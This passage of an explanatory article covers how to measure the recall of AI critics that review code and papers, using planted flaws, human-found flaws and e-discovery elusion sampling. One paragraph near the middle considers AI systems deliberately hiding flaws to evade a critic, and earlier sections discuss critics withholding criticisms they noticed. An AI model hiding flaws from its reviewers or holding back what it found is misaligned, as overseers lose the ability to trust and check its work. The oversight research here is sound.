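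Detection also depends on the reviewer's resources. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. In a separate test, they varied how much computation a reviewer could use and measured its recall on bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the severe bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code by Codex, and it fell faster on Codex's code as computation decreased.

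The team acknowledges that the test can't show whether anything new the reviewer finds with extra time is correct, because it includes only issues that people had already identified. The test's list also can't include flaws that the earlier reviewer failed to notice, or detected but didn't report. If the two reviewers have similar blind spots, the measured recall is too high.

This may be why Shen and colleagues found a larger benefit from extra work. The wrong code changes in their study had passed the task's ordinary tests and were not taken from a list of flaws that an earlier AI reviewer had found. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 33% of the wrong changes at low effort and 55% at high effort, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected 22% at low effort and 49% at high effort. However, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked. Without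 those 32, the benefit of high effort was no longer statistically clear for any model.

### Recovering withheld criticisms

The most practical remedy is to separate finding flaws from deciding which ones to report. Anthropic recommends telling Claude to report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, with a confidence level and an estimated severity for each. A later step can filter the list. Anthropic's Code Review service works in a similar way. Several agents each look for a different class of problem, and a verification step removes false positives before the developer sees the results.

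A separate filter can still discard real flaws. Kwon (2026) points out in *We Fixed the Scorer First* that deleting doubtful findings can raise precision without revealing how many of the deleted findings were real. In one of Kwon's runs, requiring models from different families to agree lowered the error rate but also cut the yield from eight findings to six. Kwon acknowledges that a single run proves little. Developers can estimate how many deleted findings were real by saving them and having people check a sample. They can also measure recall on a set of known flaws before and after filtering to see how much the filter reduces it.

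If the critic finds flaws and decides which to report in a single pass, evaluators can rerun it with an instruction to report everything. They also need a control rerun with the original prompt, because a second attempt may find new flaws by luck. Kwon ran two versions of a review system three times each on the same eight cases. Their first-round prompts were identical, but in that round one version caught the planted defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20. Suppose a critic misses 40 known flaws, a rerun with the original prompt finds 7 of them, and a rerun with the broader prompt finds 18. Then the original instruction probably accounts for about 11 of the misses. This method is an adaptation, not an established test, and it can't rule out that the broader prompt also made the critic search harder.

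Another possible method is adapted from *DistressBench*, which gave models the grading criterion they had failed and two replies to compare. About 85% of the lost credit involved criteria that the models could apply when told but had not preferred to follow, and only 4% involved an inability to tell the replies apart. Evaluators could describe a missed flaw to the critic and ask whether the item contains it, mixing in false descriptions to catch a critic that agrees with everything. If the critic can't recognize the flaw from the description, it almost certainly didn't withhold it. If it can, the result is ambiguous, because recognizing a described flaw is much easier than finding it.

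Reading the critic's reasoning gives more direct evidence but can miss some detections. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reached the right answer despite mistakes that researchers had inserted into their reasoning, without mentioning an error. The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with this behavior, which they called a "critique vector", and could change how well the models detected errors by strengthening or weakening it. Adjusting this vector might eventually help draw out criticisms that a model doesn't write down, but the experiments concerned mistakes in a model's own reasoning, and reviewing someone else's work may be different.

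## Testing the critic on planted flaws and on flaws people have found

Evaluators can measure recall directly if they have items whose flaws they know. They can get such items by planting flaws or by collecting real work in which people have already found flaws.

Suppose the critic in the running example reports 150 of 200 such flaws, or 75%. The company could use this figure to estimate how many flawed changes the critic missed in the company's own code. The critic found real serious flaws in 600 of the 10,000 code changes. If that is 75% of the flawed changes, there are 800 in total and the critic missed 200. But the test flaws may have been easier to catch than the flaws in the company's code. If recall on the company's code is only 50%, there are 1,200 flawed changes and the critic missed 600.

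The method therefore depends on how closely the known flaws resemble the unknown ones, and there are reasons to doubt the resemblance for both planted flaws and flaws people have found. Planted flaws include only those somebody thought of, and natural flaws may be of other kinds. Flaws that people have found don't include any that people are unable to find.

### How contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT

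OpenAI's 2024 work on CriticGPT is a good early example of planting, although the models are now old. McAleese and colleagues called the procedure "tampering":

1. A contractor took an answer that ChatGPT had written, consisting mostly of Python code, and edited it to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
3. The contractor ran an AI critic on the edited code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
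4. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each inserted bug, the contractor rated whether each critique included it.

The researchers call this last rating critique-bug inclusion, and it is close to recall on planted flaws. They kept some of the tampered answers for evaluation and had other contractors review them by hand. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, but also because some of them didn't know the relevant software libraries.

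The researchers didn't strictly enforce the check in step 3, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The check also makes recall look worse. For example, if a critic catches half of the candidate bugs 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, its average recall is 60%. A bug passes the check only if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts, which happens with 27% of the easy bugs (1 − 0.9³) and 97% of the hard ones (1 − 0.3³). Most of the bugs that pass are therefore hard, and the critic's average recall on all the bugs that pass is only 43%.

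A set of bugs selected in this way is useful for training a critic, but a critic's absolute recall on it means little. Comparisons between critics can also be unfair, because the check removes bugs that one particular critic finds easy. Contractors checked much of the data against ChatGPT and much of it against an early version of CriticGPT. The results may understate the models' lead over human reviewers, since nobody removed the bugs that people found easy.

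McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell tampered code from untouched code. Small models struggled to do this, which suggests that the edits left no obvious traces. This check seems worth copying, because if planted flaws have a recognizable style, a critic can find them by noticing the edit and will do much worse on natural flaws.

### Planted flaws can be harder or easier than natural ones

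The same researchers compared the inserted bugs with "human-detected" ones, which raters had pointed out when they gave a ChatGPT answer a low score. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch, which isn't surprising because a person had already caught every bug in the second group. The human-detected bugs were more natural in that a model had really made them.

Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT did better on inserted bugs than on human-detected ones, because it had learned to omit error types that were rare among the inserted bugs. For most of the project, the team mainly measured progress by how often critiques mentioned the inserted bugs, which couldn't reveal this problem. Developers who train a critic on planted flaws should probably test it on flaws from a different source.

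*RTLReviewBench* provides a cleaner comparison, and its planted flaws were easier to find. It includes 42 hardware designs, each with two faulty versions. One contains a real mistake by a language model. The other is a "mutant", which a program made with a single automatic edit, such as swapping an operator. Twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (94.4% recall) and 9 of 504 mutants (98.2% recall). The difference is small in percentage points, but a test with only mutants would have understated the miss rate on real bugs by about two-thirds. One plausible explanation in the paper is that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right.

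These results are compatible. CriticGPT's contractors tried to make their bugs subtle, whereas bugs inserted by a mutation program aren't chosen for subtlety. The natural bugs were also found in different ways, the ChatGPT bugs by people reading and the hardware bugs by simulation. There is no general rule about whether recall on planted flaws is too high or too low.

Simulation and other automatic tests are a third source of known flaws, because they can expose bugs that no reader noticed. McAleese and colleagues used such tests to evaluate critics on difficult programming problems. They took pairs of solutions by ChatGPT, one of which passed the problem's tests and one of which failed, and asked contractors to say which was correct. The critics didn't help the contractors significantly, because they couldn't spot the bugs. The researchers suspect that the critics were at a disadvantage,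 because the model had made many attempts at each problem before it produced a correct solution, while the critics received much less computing power.

Tests can be wrong too. In 6 of the 120 hardware designs that *RTLReviewBench* started with, the supposedly faulty version was logically equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half of the apparent misses. A critic with high recall misses few real flaws, so a few errors in the answer key can make up a large share of its apparent misses.

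### Planted errors in scientific papers

The most detailed recent test of this kind is by Zubeldia and colleagues, who planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types:

- Citation errors misrepresent what a cited paper found.
- Numerical errors include percentages that add up to more than 100.
- Mathematical errors include flipped signs and missing terms.
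- General errors range from typos to an abstract that contradicts the paper.

Each type of error had three levels of severity (subtle, clear and blatant). The researchers made three altered copies of each paper, with one error of each type per copy, and kept a fourth copy unaltered. An AI model proposed the edits, and a program rejected any that broke the document or changed which papers it cited.

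Twelve AI reviewers then read the copies. The table lists five of them and the percentage of planted errors each detected, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numerical | Mathematical | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
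| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |

Skepthical is a system by the same researchers that combines models from three companies with software for checking calculations. Each figure for a single type is based on about 45 errors, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Some differences are much larger. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 detected about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A detailed prompt raised Gemini's detection rate on astrophysics papers from 12% to 37%.

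Detection rates generally rose with the severity of the error. Skepthical, GPT-5.5 and Claude Code (the last two given the detailed prompt) caught 57–73% of the subtle errors. Two small reviewers with downloadable weights caught less than 5% of even the blatant ones.

Citation errors were the hardest type for most of the strong reviewers, partly because many of these errors can't be detected without reading the cited paper. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical was required to download them, and it had by far the highest detection rate for citation errors in astrophysics. Its advantage disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because that literature was already in the models' training data.

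The unaltered copies were used to measure false alarms. A panel of models, with some automatic checks, classified each reported problem as genuine, false or ambiguous. In astrophysics, less than 9% of each system's reports were judged false, except for the two small reviewers. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of the nine other systems, but between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with the detailed prompt. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. For the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints.

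These "clean" copies have no planted errors, but they are real papers and can contain real errors. Finding or missing one of those doesn't change a reviewer's recall.

Some of the planted errors also seem too minor for measuring recall on serious flaws. One edit removed "Schechter-like" from the description of a model, which made the sentence less specific but not false. Another changed "effect" to "affect". A critic can reasonably ignore both. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their error types may not reflect the errors that occur naturally in papers.

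#### Checking that planted errors are detectable

It is unfair to blame a critic for missing a flaw that nothing in the item reveals. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, criticizes earlier tests for rarely checking whether the item reveals the flaw. Alharbi's test used 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and left the contradicting evidence in place. For example, an abstract might list a method as 2.5 times faster while the results still showed 2.25 times.

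Two older models with downloadable weights detected only 12.1% of the errors. Adding a short instruction to cross-check claims raised this to 22.2%. Detection again varied by type of error. Without that instruction, one model caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any statement that reversed the direction of a trend.

Checking that flaws are detectable makes a low score easier to interpret, but it also narrows the test. Many natural errors leave no contradiction elsewhere in the paper. If a researcher typed the wrong number into a spreadsheet, every table and sentence based on that number may agree with the others. A test that includes only visible contradictions will probably overestimate recall on such errors.

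#### The AI Correctness Checker

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured both recall and precision for the AI Correctness Checker, a system based on GPT-5. The checker looks for objective mistakes in papers, and a second pass removes reports that seem wrong.

To measure recall, the researchers chose five machine-learning papers that at least one of them had co-authored. They made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy, 90 in all. Some were simple miscalculations, while others required specialist knowledge. The checker found 60.0% of the planted mistakes on average over three runs. To measure precision, they examined 316 reports about 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%.

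The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in a sample of 2,500 published papers. If 83.2% of those were real (the precision) and they made up 60% of all the mistakes (the recall), the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). Bianchi and colleagues say only that their count is probably too low. Their caution seems right, because the recall figure comes from mistakes planted in five papers. The precision figure has a narrower problem, because all 60 papers used to measure it contained at least one report that the checker had marked as potentially substantive.

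The planted mistakes included trivial ones, such as incorrect cross-references, so the 60% also doesn't measure recall for serious flaws. People considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes in published papers to be potentially substantive.

### Testing on flaws that people have found

Flaws from real work avoid the problem of artificial errors and are often easy to collect from bug reports and old reviews, but how people found them matters.

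In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with bug reports from open-source Python projects and the code changes that fixed them. They traced each fix back to the earlier change that introduced the bug, then asked AI reviewers to review that earlier change. Each task has one known defect. The main measure, the Known-Defect Detection Rate, is the share of known defects that at least one comment identifies.

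They tested four models, each in two versions, on 174 of these defects. One version reviewed the code once, and the other also criticized and revised its review. Even the best systems detected only about a third of the defects. The two strongest models did better on defects labeled high severity, detecting 46% and 49% of them, compared with 27% and 26% of medium-severity ones. None of the eight reviewers could run code or use other tools, so reviewers that can might do better.

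Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1% of the known defects, although the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. Useful comments included suggestions about style as well as correct reports of serious flaws. Still, a developer who judged the product by its comments could easily overlook the more than 90% of known defects it missed.

The one-third figure is biased in both directions. All of the defects had escaped whatever review the projects did at the time, so they were presumably harder to catch than average. But a model had removed defects that it classified as impossible for reviewers to infer from the code, which made the test easier. The tested models may also have seen the bugs and their fixes in training. The figure also depends on the judge, and Pereira and colleagues consider comparisons by the same judge more reliable than absolute scores.

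c-CRAB, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from human review comments, uses problems that people caught before the code went live. Each of four AI tools passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of its 234 tests. Together they passed 97, or 41.5%. Human reviewers score 100%, but only because the test consists of problems they raised. Because a pass requires the right repair, the tools probably noticed more of the problems than these figures suggest.

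The tools did best on robustness and functional correctness and worst on documentation and design. Many human comments concerned the conventions of a particular project, which outsiders can't easily infer from the code. For 42 of the 234 tests, passing depends on how the code behaves when it runs, and the tools passed 31–38% of these. Codex passed 38% of them but only 16% of the remaining tests, which mostly check the text or structure of the code. Its overall pass rate of 20% therefore probably understates its performance for a company that cares mainly about malfunctions.

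Recall can be far lower for other kinds of work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* tested three AI reviewers on changes to instruction files for coding agents. They recovered only 1.3–3.9% of 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised and the researchers had validated. The concerns that only people raised were often that an instruction was unnecessary, out of date or made up. In the study's sample of real projects, surface structure accounted for 19.0% of AI reviewers' concerns and 2.8% of people's. A critic's recall on planted calculation errors gives no reason to expect figures this low.

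### Flaws missing from people's lists

A list of human-found flaws is almost always incomplete. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for software bugs. They took snapshots of 20 code repositories from the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked coding agents to find bugs in the snapshots.

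Agents that had to audit an entire repository in one session found less than 1% of the listed bugs. Splitting each repository into small groups of files raised recall about tenfold. The highest recall was 20.8%, from a run that reported 8,285 bugs. No model had a precision above 8.1% when only listed bugs counted as correct.

Most of the unmatched reports were nevertheless real bugs. A panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed 84% of the reports it examined. The maintainers' list was also incomplete. Paina and colleagues estimate from the pace of repairs that maintainers would fix 5,200–5,900 of the original bugs within five years and 7,200–9,400 within ten, so the list of 2,457 contains less than half of the bugs they would eventually fix.

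The agents and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bug. Local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the agents' findings and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice bugs that cause visible failures when they use the software, whereas agents notice faulty logic when they read the code.

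Such differences bias estimates of recall. Suppose there are 500 flaws of type A and 500 of type B, and the critic finds 80% of type A and 20% of type B. Its true recall is 50%.

| What people find | Flaws on people's list | Critic finds | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of A, 20% of B | 400 A, 100 B | 320 A, 20 B | 340/500 = 68% |
| 20% of A, 80% of B | 100 A, 400 B | 20% of B, 80% of A: 80 A, 80 B | 160/500 = 32% |

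Measured recall is too high if people and the critic find the same kinds of flaw easy to spot, and too low if they have different strengths. Overestimation is especially likely when an earlier AI reviewer supplied the known flaws, as in OpenAI's test of its Codex reviewer.

The results of Paina and colleagues look more like the second case. If so, 20.8% underestimates the best agent's recall on all real bugs, though it is less clear that it underestimates recall on serious ones. The researchers estimate that more than two-thirds of the valid bugs agents reported would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Maintainers may not know about these bugs, or may not consider them worth fixing. The list doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two have opposite implications for the critic's value.

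### Reweighting by type of flaw

Evaluators can correct for an unrepresentative mix of flaws if they know the critic's recall on each type and how common each type is in real work. They multiply each type's recall by its share of natural flaws and add the results:

overall recall = (share of type 1 × recall on type 1) + (share of type 2 × recall on type 2) + …

Suppose a critic reports 90% of numerical errors and 20% of omissions. A test with equal numbers of both gives a recall of 55%. But if only 20% of the serious flaws in real work are numerical errors and 80% are omissions, the estimate is much lower:

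(0.20 × 90%) + (0.80 × 20%) = 34%

Survey researchers routinely reweight in this way when a sample contains, say, too many older people. Applying it to planted flaws is an adaptation.

The natural shares are hard to find. The mix of flaws that the critic reports is a poor estimate because it overrepresents the types the critic is good at finding. Out of 100 natural flaws in this example, the critic finds 18 numerical errors and 16 omissions, so numerical errors appear to make up 53% of the total. Reweighting with these shares gives a recall of 57%, which is further from the true value than the original 55%. Dividing each count by the critic's recall on that type gives the correct numbers (18/0.9 = 20 and 16/0.2 = 80), but only if the critic is as good at finding natural flaws of each type as planted ones. A more direct approach is to check a random sample of items thoroughly and count the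 flaws of each type.

The correction can also be small if recall varies little between types. The AI Correctness Checker found 66.7% of planted mathematical mistakes, 61.9% of mistakes in tables and figures, 55.9% of those in text and 53.8% of incorrect cross-references. In published papers, these types made up 54.0%, 9.3%, 31.4% and 5.3% of its reports. Dividing each share by the recall for that type, as above, and assuming equal precision for every type, gives an overall recall of about 62%, compared with the original 60%. Types that describe where a mistake appears may be less informative than types that describe what someone must do to notice it.

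Recall estimates are also imprecise when the sample of planted flaws is small. If the evaluators planted only ten omissions and the critic found two, a 95% confidence interval for its recall on omissions runs from about 3% to 56%. Since omissions have a weight of 80%, overall recall could be anywhere from 20% to 63%, even if the 90% for numerical errors were exact. It makes sense to plant more flaws of the types that are common in real work or that the critic often misses.

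Even with large samples, reweighting corrects for the mix of flaw types but not for differences between planted and natural flaws of the same type. Evaluators can plant an omission by deleting a paragraph, but other parts of the document may still refer to it. A natural omission often leaves no such clue, because the author never thought of the missing material. If recall on natural omissions is 10% rather than 20%, overall recall in the example falls from 34% to 26%.

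### Kinds of flaw that nobody planted or found

Reweighting fails for a kind of flaw that appears in neither source. Evaluators have no recall figure for it and usually don't know how common it is, so they implicitly give it a weight of zero.

Suppose that a quarter of the serious flaws in the example are of a third kind, such as failures that occur only when two individually harmless code changes interact. The other three-quarters have the same mix as before, with a recall of 34%. If r is the critic's unknown recall on the third kind, then:

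overall recall = (0.75 × 34%) + (0.25 × r)

The result is 25.5% if the critic misses all of these flaws and 50.5% if it catches them all. Planting more numerical errors and omissions would not narrow this range, and no one could calculate the range without knowing about the third kind of flaw.

The effect can be large. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 detected 61% of all the errors planted in astrophysics papers. If Zubeldia and colleagues had not thought of planting citation errors, the figure would have been about 76%. Evaluators can recalculate the figure for their own data, leaving out one type of error at a time. This doesn't reveal which types are missing, but a large change is a warning that the overall figure depends heavily on which types somebody thought to include.

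Flaws that an AI system hides on purpose are a particularly worrying gap. Recchia and colleagues suggest that future datasets could use adversarial training to produce errors like those of AI systems trying to evade detection. CriticGPT's contractors did something similar on a small scale when they checked the bugs they had planted against a critic, but a capable model could try far more variations than a person and keep only those that the critic consistently misses. A critic's recall on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of its recall on deliberately hidden ones.

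## Sampling the work that the critic passed

Tests on known flaws can't show how often a critic misses the kinds of flaw that nobody planted or listed. A random sample of the items that the critic passed can include those kinds, in roughly their natural proportions. People still have to find the flaws in the sample, but they need to search only a few hundred items instead of thousands.

Elusion sampling is an established practice in e-discovery. At the end of a document review, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents. The share of the sample that is relevant is an estimate of elusion, the share of all discarded documents that are relevant. The method can be adapted fairly directly to AI critics by having people check a random sample of the work the critic passed. Anthropic already has people check some of its automated approvals, and these checks could provide the necessary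 data if the company chose the approvals at random.

### From a sample to an estimate of recall

For the running example of 10,000 code changes, the procedure would be:

1. The company lists the 8,800 changes that the critic passed and draws 600 at random, giving every change the same chance of selection.
2. Auditors search each of the 600 thoroughly for serious flaws, applying the written severity standard. They don't see the critic's verdict.
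3. They find a serious flaw in 6 changes, so estimated elusion is 6/600, or 1%.
4. If 1% of all 8,800 passed changes are flawed, the critic missed about 88.
5. People have already confirmed 600 flawed changes among those the critic flagged, so item-level recall is 600/(600 + 88), or 87%.

Auditors who receive only passed changes know the critic's verdict on all of them. Grossman and Cormack recommend shuffling discarded documents with selected ones, since reviewers judge a document differently if they know which pile it came from. To hide the verdict on code changes, the company could mix in some flagged ones, without the critic's comments and as they were before anyone fixed them.

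*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) suggests a second pass after the blind one, in which reviewers look again at the documents where they disagreed with the original classification and may change their minds. This catches careless judgments, but it also gives auditors a chance to explain away the critic's misses, so it's important that they log every change, as the paper advises.

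The result is uncertain because six is a small number. Another random sample of 600 might have contained three flawed changes, or ten. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. If the company repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true elusion. Oard and Webber describe the "exact" or Clopper–Pearson interval, which excludes values of elusion that would make the observed count very unlikely. If elusion were 0.37%, a sample of 600 would contain six or more flawed changes only 2.5% of the time. If it were 2.16%, the sample would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These two values are the ends of the interval, and each one gives a value for recall:

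| | Elusion | Missed changes | Item-level recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.37% | 32 | 600/632 = 95% |
| Best estimate | 1.00% | 88 | 600/688 = 87% |
| Upper end | 2.16% | 190 | 600/790 = 76% |

So recall is probably between 76% and 95%. A simpler textbook formula, the Wald interval, gives 79% to 97%, but Oard and Webber warn that it is inaccurate when the proportion is close to zero, as elusion usually is.

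The elusion interval is easy to convert into a recall interval here because people checked all 1,200 flagged changes, so the example treats the number of finds as known. If they had checked only a sample of the flagged changes, the numbers of finds and misses would both be estimates. Oard and Webber report a comparison of nine approximate recall intervals for that situation. Only the intervals based on a particular kind of Bayesian simulation were unbiased.

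A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. Auditing four times as many passed changes would make it about half as wide. If the company audited 2,400 passed changes and found 24 flawed ones, the estimate would still be 87% and the interval would be 82% to 91%.

Reviewing each item also takes much longer than in e-discovery. Reviewers in the experiments that Oard and Webber cite averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour, so they could read 600 in 24 to 30 hours. The people who reviewed code for comparison with CriticGPT took about 50 minutes per answer. At that speed, 600 changes would take about 500 hours and 2,400 would take about 2,000. Those reviewers also missed many of the bugs, and any flaw an auditor overlooks makes elusion seem lower than it is.

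### Low elusion can go with low recall

Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 code changes contain a serious flaw. A different critic flags 100 changes, of which 20 are among the flawed ones. It passes the other 9,900, including 80 with a serious flaw:

elusion = 80/9,900 = 0.8%

recall = 20/100 = 20%

Because flaws are so rare here, this critic has a lower elusion than the 1% in the running example, even though it misses four out of every five flawed changes. Ahmadia and colleagues say that people often misread an elusion of 3% as a recall of 97%. In their example of a million documents, 10% of which are relevant, an elusion of 5% corresponds to a recall of 55%.

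The same audit result can therefore be good or bad news. In *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by the professional association ACEDS, e-discovery specialist Lilith Bat-Leah compares two reviews that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contains 5 relevant ones. The 95% interval for elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, is therefore about 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 missed documents.

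| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Relevant documents missed | 400–3,000 | 400–3,000 |
| Recall | 91–99% | 57–91% |

### What a clean sample proves

If auditors find no serious flaws in 300 passed changes, the critic may still have missed some. If elusion were 1%, each sampled change would have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance that all 300 were sound would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that elusion is no higher than about 1%.

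This is an example of the rule of three, a shortcut that Ahmadia and colleagues recommend. After a clean sample of n items, the upper limit on elusion is about 3/n with 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack conclude from 1,600 clean documents that elusion is at most 0.23%, which is slightly more cautious than the 0.19% that the rule of three gives. Their limit is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

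For the critic in the running example, an elusion of at most 1% means at most 88 missed changes, so recall is at least 87%. For the critic that found only 20 flawed changes, the same clean sample gives almost no assurance about recall. That critic passed 9,900 changes, and 1% of those is 99, so its recall could be as low as 17% (20/119). At its true elusion of 0.8%, a sample of 300 would be clean about 9% of the time.

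The 95% figure also assumes that the company chose the sample size in advance and drew one sample. A company that keeps drawing new samples until one is clean can't claim the same confidence.

### Why rare flaws need larger samples

The most direct way to estimate recall is to audit a random sample of the whole collection, both flagged and passed, and calculate what share of the flawed items the critic caught. Only the flawed items in the sample provide information about recall. Ahmadia and colleagues correct a common mistake on this point. Lawyers often hear that a sample of 385 documents gives a margin of error of five percentage points with 95% confidence. For recall, that means 385 *relevant* documents, so the total sample has to be much larger:

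| Prevalence | Items to audit for 385 flawed ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,850 |
| 2% | 19,250 |
| 1% | 38,500 |

The figure of 385 assumes the worst case, in which recall is about 50%. If recall is 87%, about 170 flawed items would be enough. But only roughly 7% of the changes in the running example are flawed, so the company would still have to audit about 2,500 changes.

Sampling only the passed items takes less work because people have already counted the critic's finds, but the estimate is still imprecise when flaws are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents with about 10,000 relevant ones. The review selects 8,500 documents and discards the rest. Lawyers then read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones, which implies about 3,290 misses and a recall of 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. That interval is probably too narrow, because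 it treats the total of 10,000 as known when it is also estimated from a sample.

Bat-Leah's solution is to start with a recall target and work backward to the sample size. In the second of her two reviews, the lawyers found 4,000 relevant documents, and she sets a minimum recall of 75%:

1. The largest total consistent with the target is 4,000/0.75 = 5,333 relevant documents, so the review can have missed at most 1,333.
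2. Those would be 1.33% of the 100,000 unread documents, so elusion must be below 1.33%.
3. A sample of 1,078 documents with no more than 7 relevant ones is enough to show this with 95% confidence.

If the lawyers find three relevant documents in the sample, recall is between 83% and 99%.

With the same method, auditors must check many more changes when flaws are rarer. If the company in the running example wants to show a recall of at least 90%, its critic can have missed at most 66 flawed changes, or 0.75% of the 8,800 it passed. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 400 would be enough. If the critic had found only 60 flawed changes, it could have missed only 6, and the rule of three would require a clean sample of 4,400, or half the changes it passed. (About 3,100 would be enough, because the rule doesn't account for how much of the 8,800 the company has already checked.) If the critic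 had found only 6, a single miss would put recall below 90%, so auditors would have to check nearly all 8,800.

Requiring a sample with no flaws is also a harsh test. In the running example, a critic with 95% recall would have missed about 32 flawed changes, and a random sample of 400 would contain at least one of them about three-quarters of the time. It is usually better to draw a larger sample and allow a few flaws, as Bat-Leah does.

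In e-discovery, many protocols use a sample of about 2,400 documents. Oard and Webber trace this number to the goal of estimating a proportion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin applies to prevalence or elusion, not recall, and Grossman and Cormack urge lawyers to stop believing that 2,400 documents will estimate every quantity that precisely. In the running example, if elusion were two percentage points higher than estimated, there would be 176 more missed changes and recall would be 69% instead of 87%.

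### Sampling risky items more heavily

The company can learn more from 600 audits if it knows which passed changes are more likely to contain serious flaws. It could create a high-risk group of changes to payment or login code and changes in which the critic identified possible flaws but didn't report them. It then draws a separate random sample from each group and audits a larger share of the high-risk one. This method, called stratified sampling, is standard in surveys and common in e-discovery. Grouping code changes by these signs of risk is an adaptation.

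Suppose that 800 of the 8,800 passed changes are high-risk and 8,000 are routine:

| | High-risk | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed changes | 800 | 8,000 | 8,800 |
| Changes audited | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Flawed changes in the sample | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Passed changes that each audited change represents | 4 | 20 | |
| Estimated missed changes | 12 × 4 = 48 | 2 × 20 = 40 | 88 |

The weights matter because the company audited one in four high-risk changes but only one in 20 routine ones. Without the weights, 14 flawed changes in 600 would give an estimated elusion of 2.3%, or 205 missed changes, and an estimated recall of 75% instead of 87%.

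If these estimates match the true numbers, a simple random sample would need about 780 changes to be as precise as the stratified sample of 600, so stratification reduces the work by about a quarter. The reduction depends heavily on how well the groups separate flawed changes from sound ones. If 80 of the 88 missed changes were in the high-risk group, a simple random sample would need about 1,700 changes to be as precise.

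Oard and Webber report a similar benefit for a collection of 500,000 documents, of which a search has retrieved 5,000. They compare ways of dividing 2,400 assessments between the retrieved and unretrieved documents to estimate the total number of relevant documents. Giving 10% of the assessments to the retrieved documents, which are 1% of the collection, narrows the range of likely estimates by almost a quarter compared with simple random sampling. About 1,360 assessments divided this way would give an estimate as precise as a simple random sample of 2,400. Giving half of the assessments to the retrieved documents loses nearly all of this benefit, because too few are left for the 495,000 unretrieved documents.

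A company that samples code this way should therefore not neglect the routine group. In the example, two flawed changes account for 40 of the 88 estimated misses, and a third flawed change would have added 20. If the company audited no routine changes, it would have no evidence about 8,000 of the 8,800 changes.

### The argument over relying on elusion alone

Elusion samples have prominent critics within e-discovery. Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, argues in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that these samples can make recall look much higher than it is. He is writing about a common form of review in which software ranks the documents, people read those at the top, and nobody reads the rest. The elusion sample comes only from the unread documents, so the recall calculation assumes that people correctly judged every document they read.

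Forrest illustrates the problem with an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Read and judged relevant | Read and judged irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |
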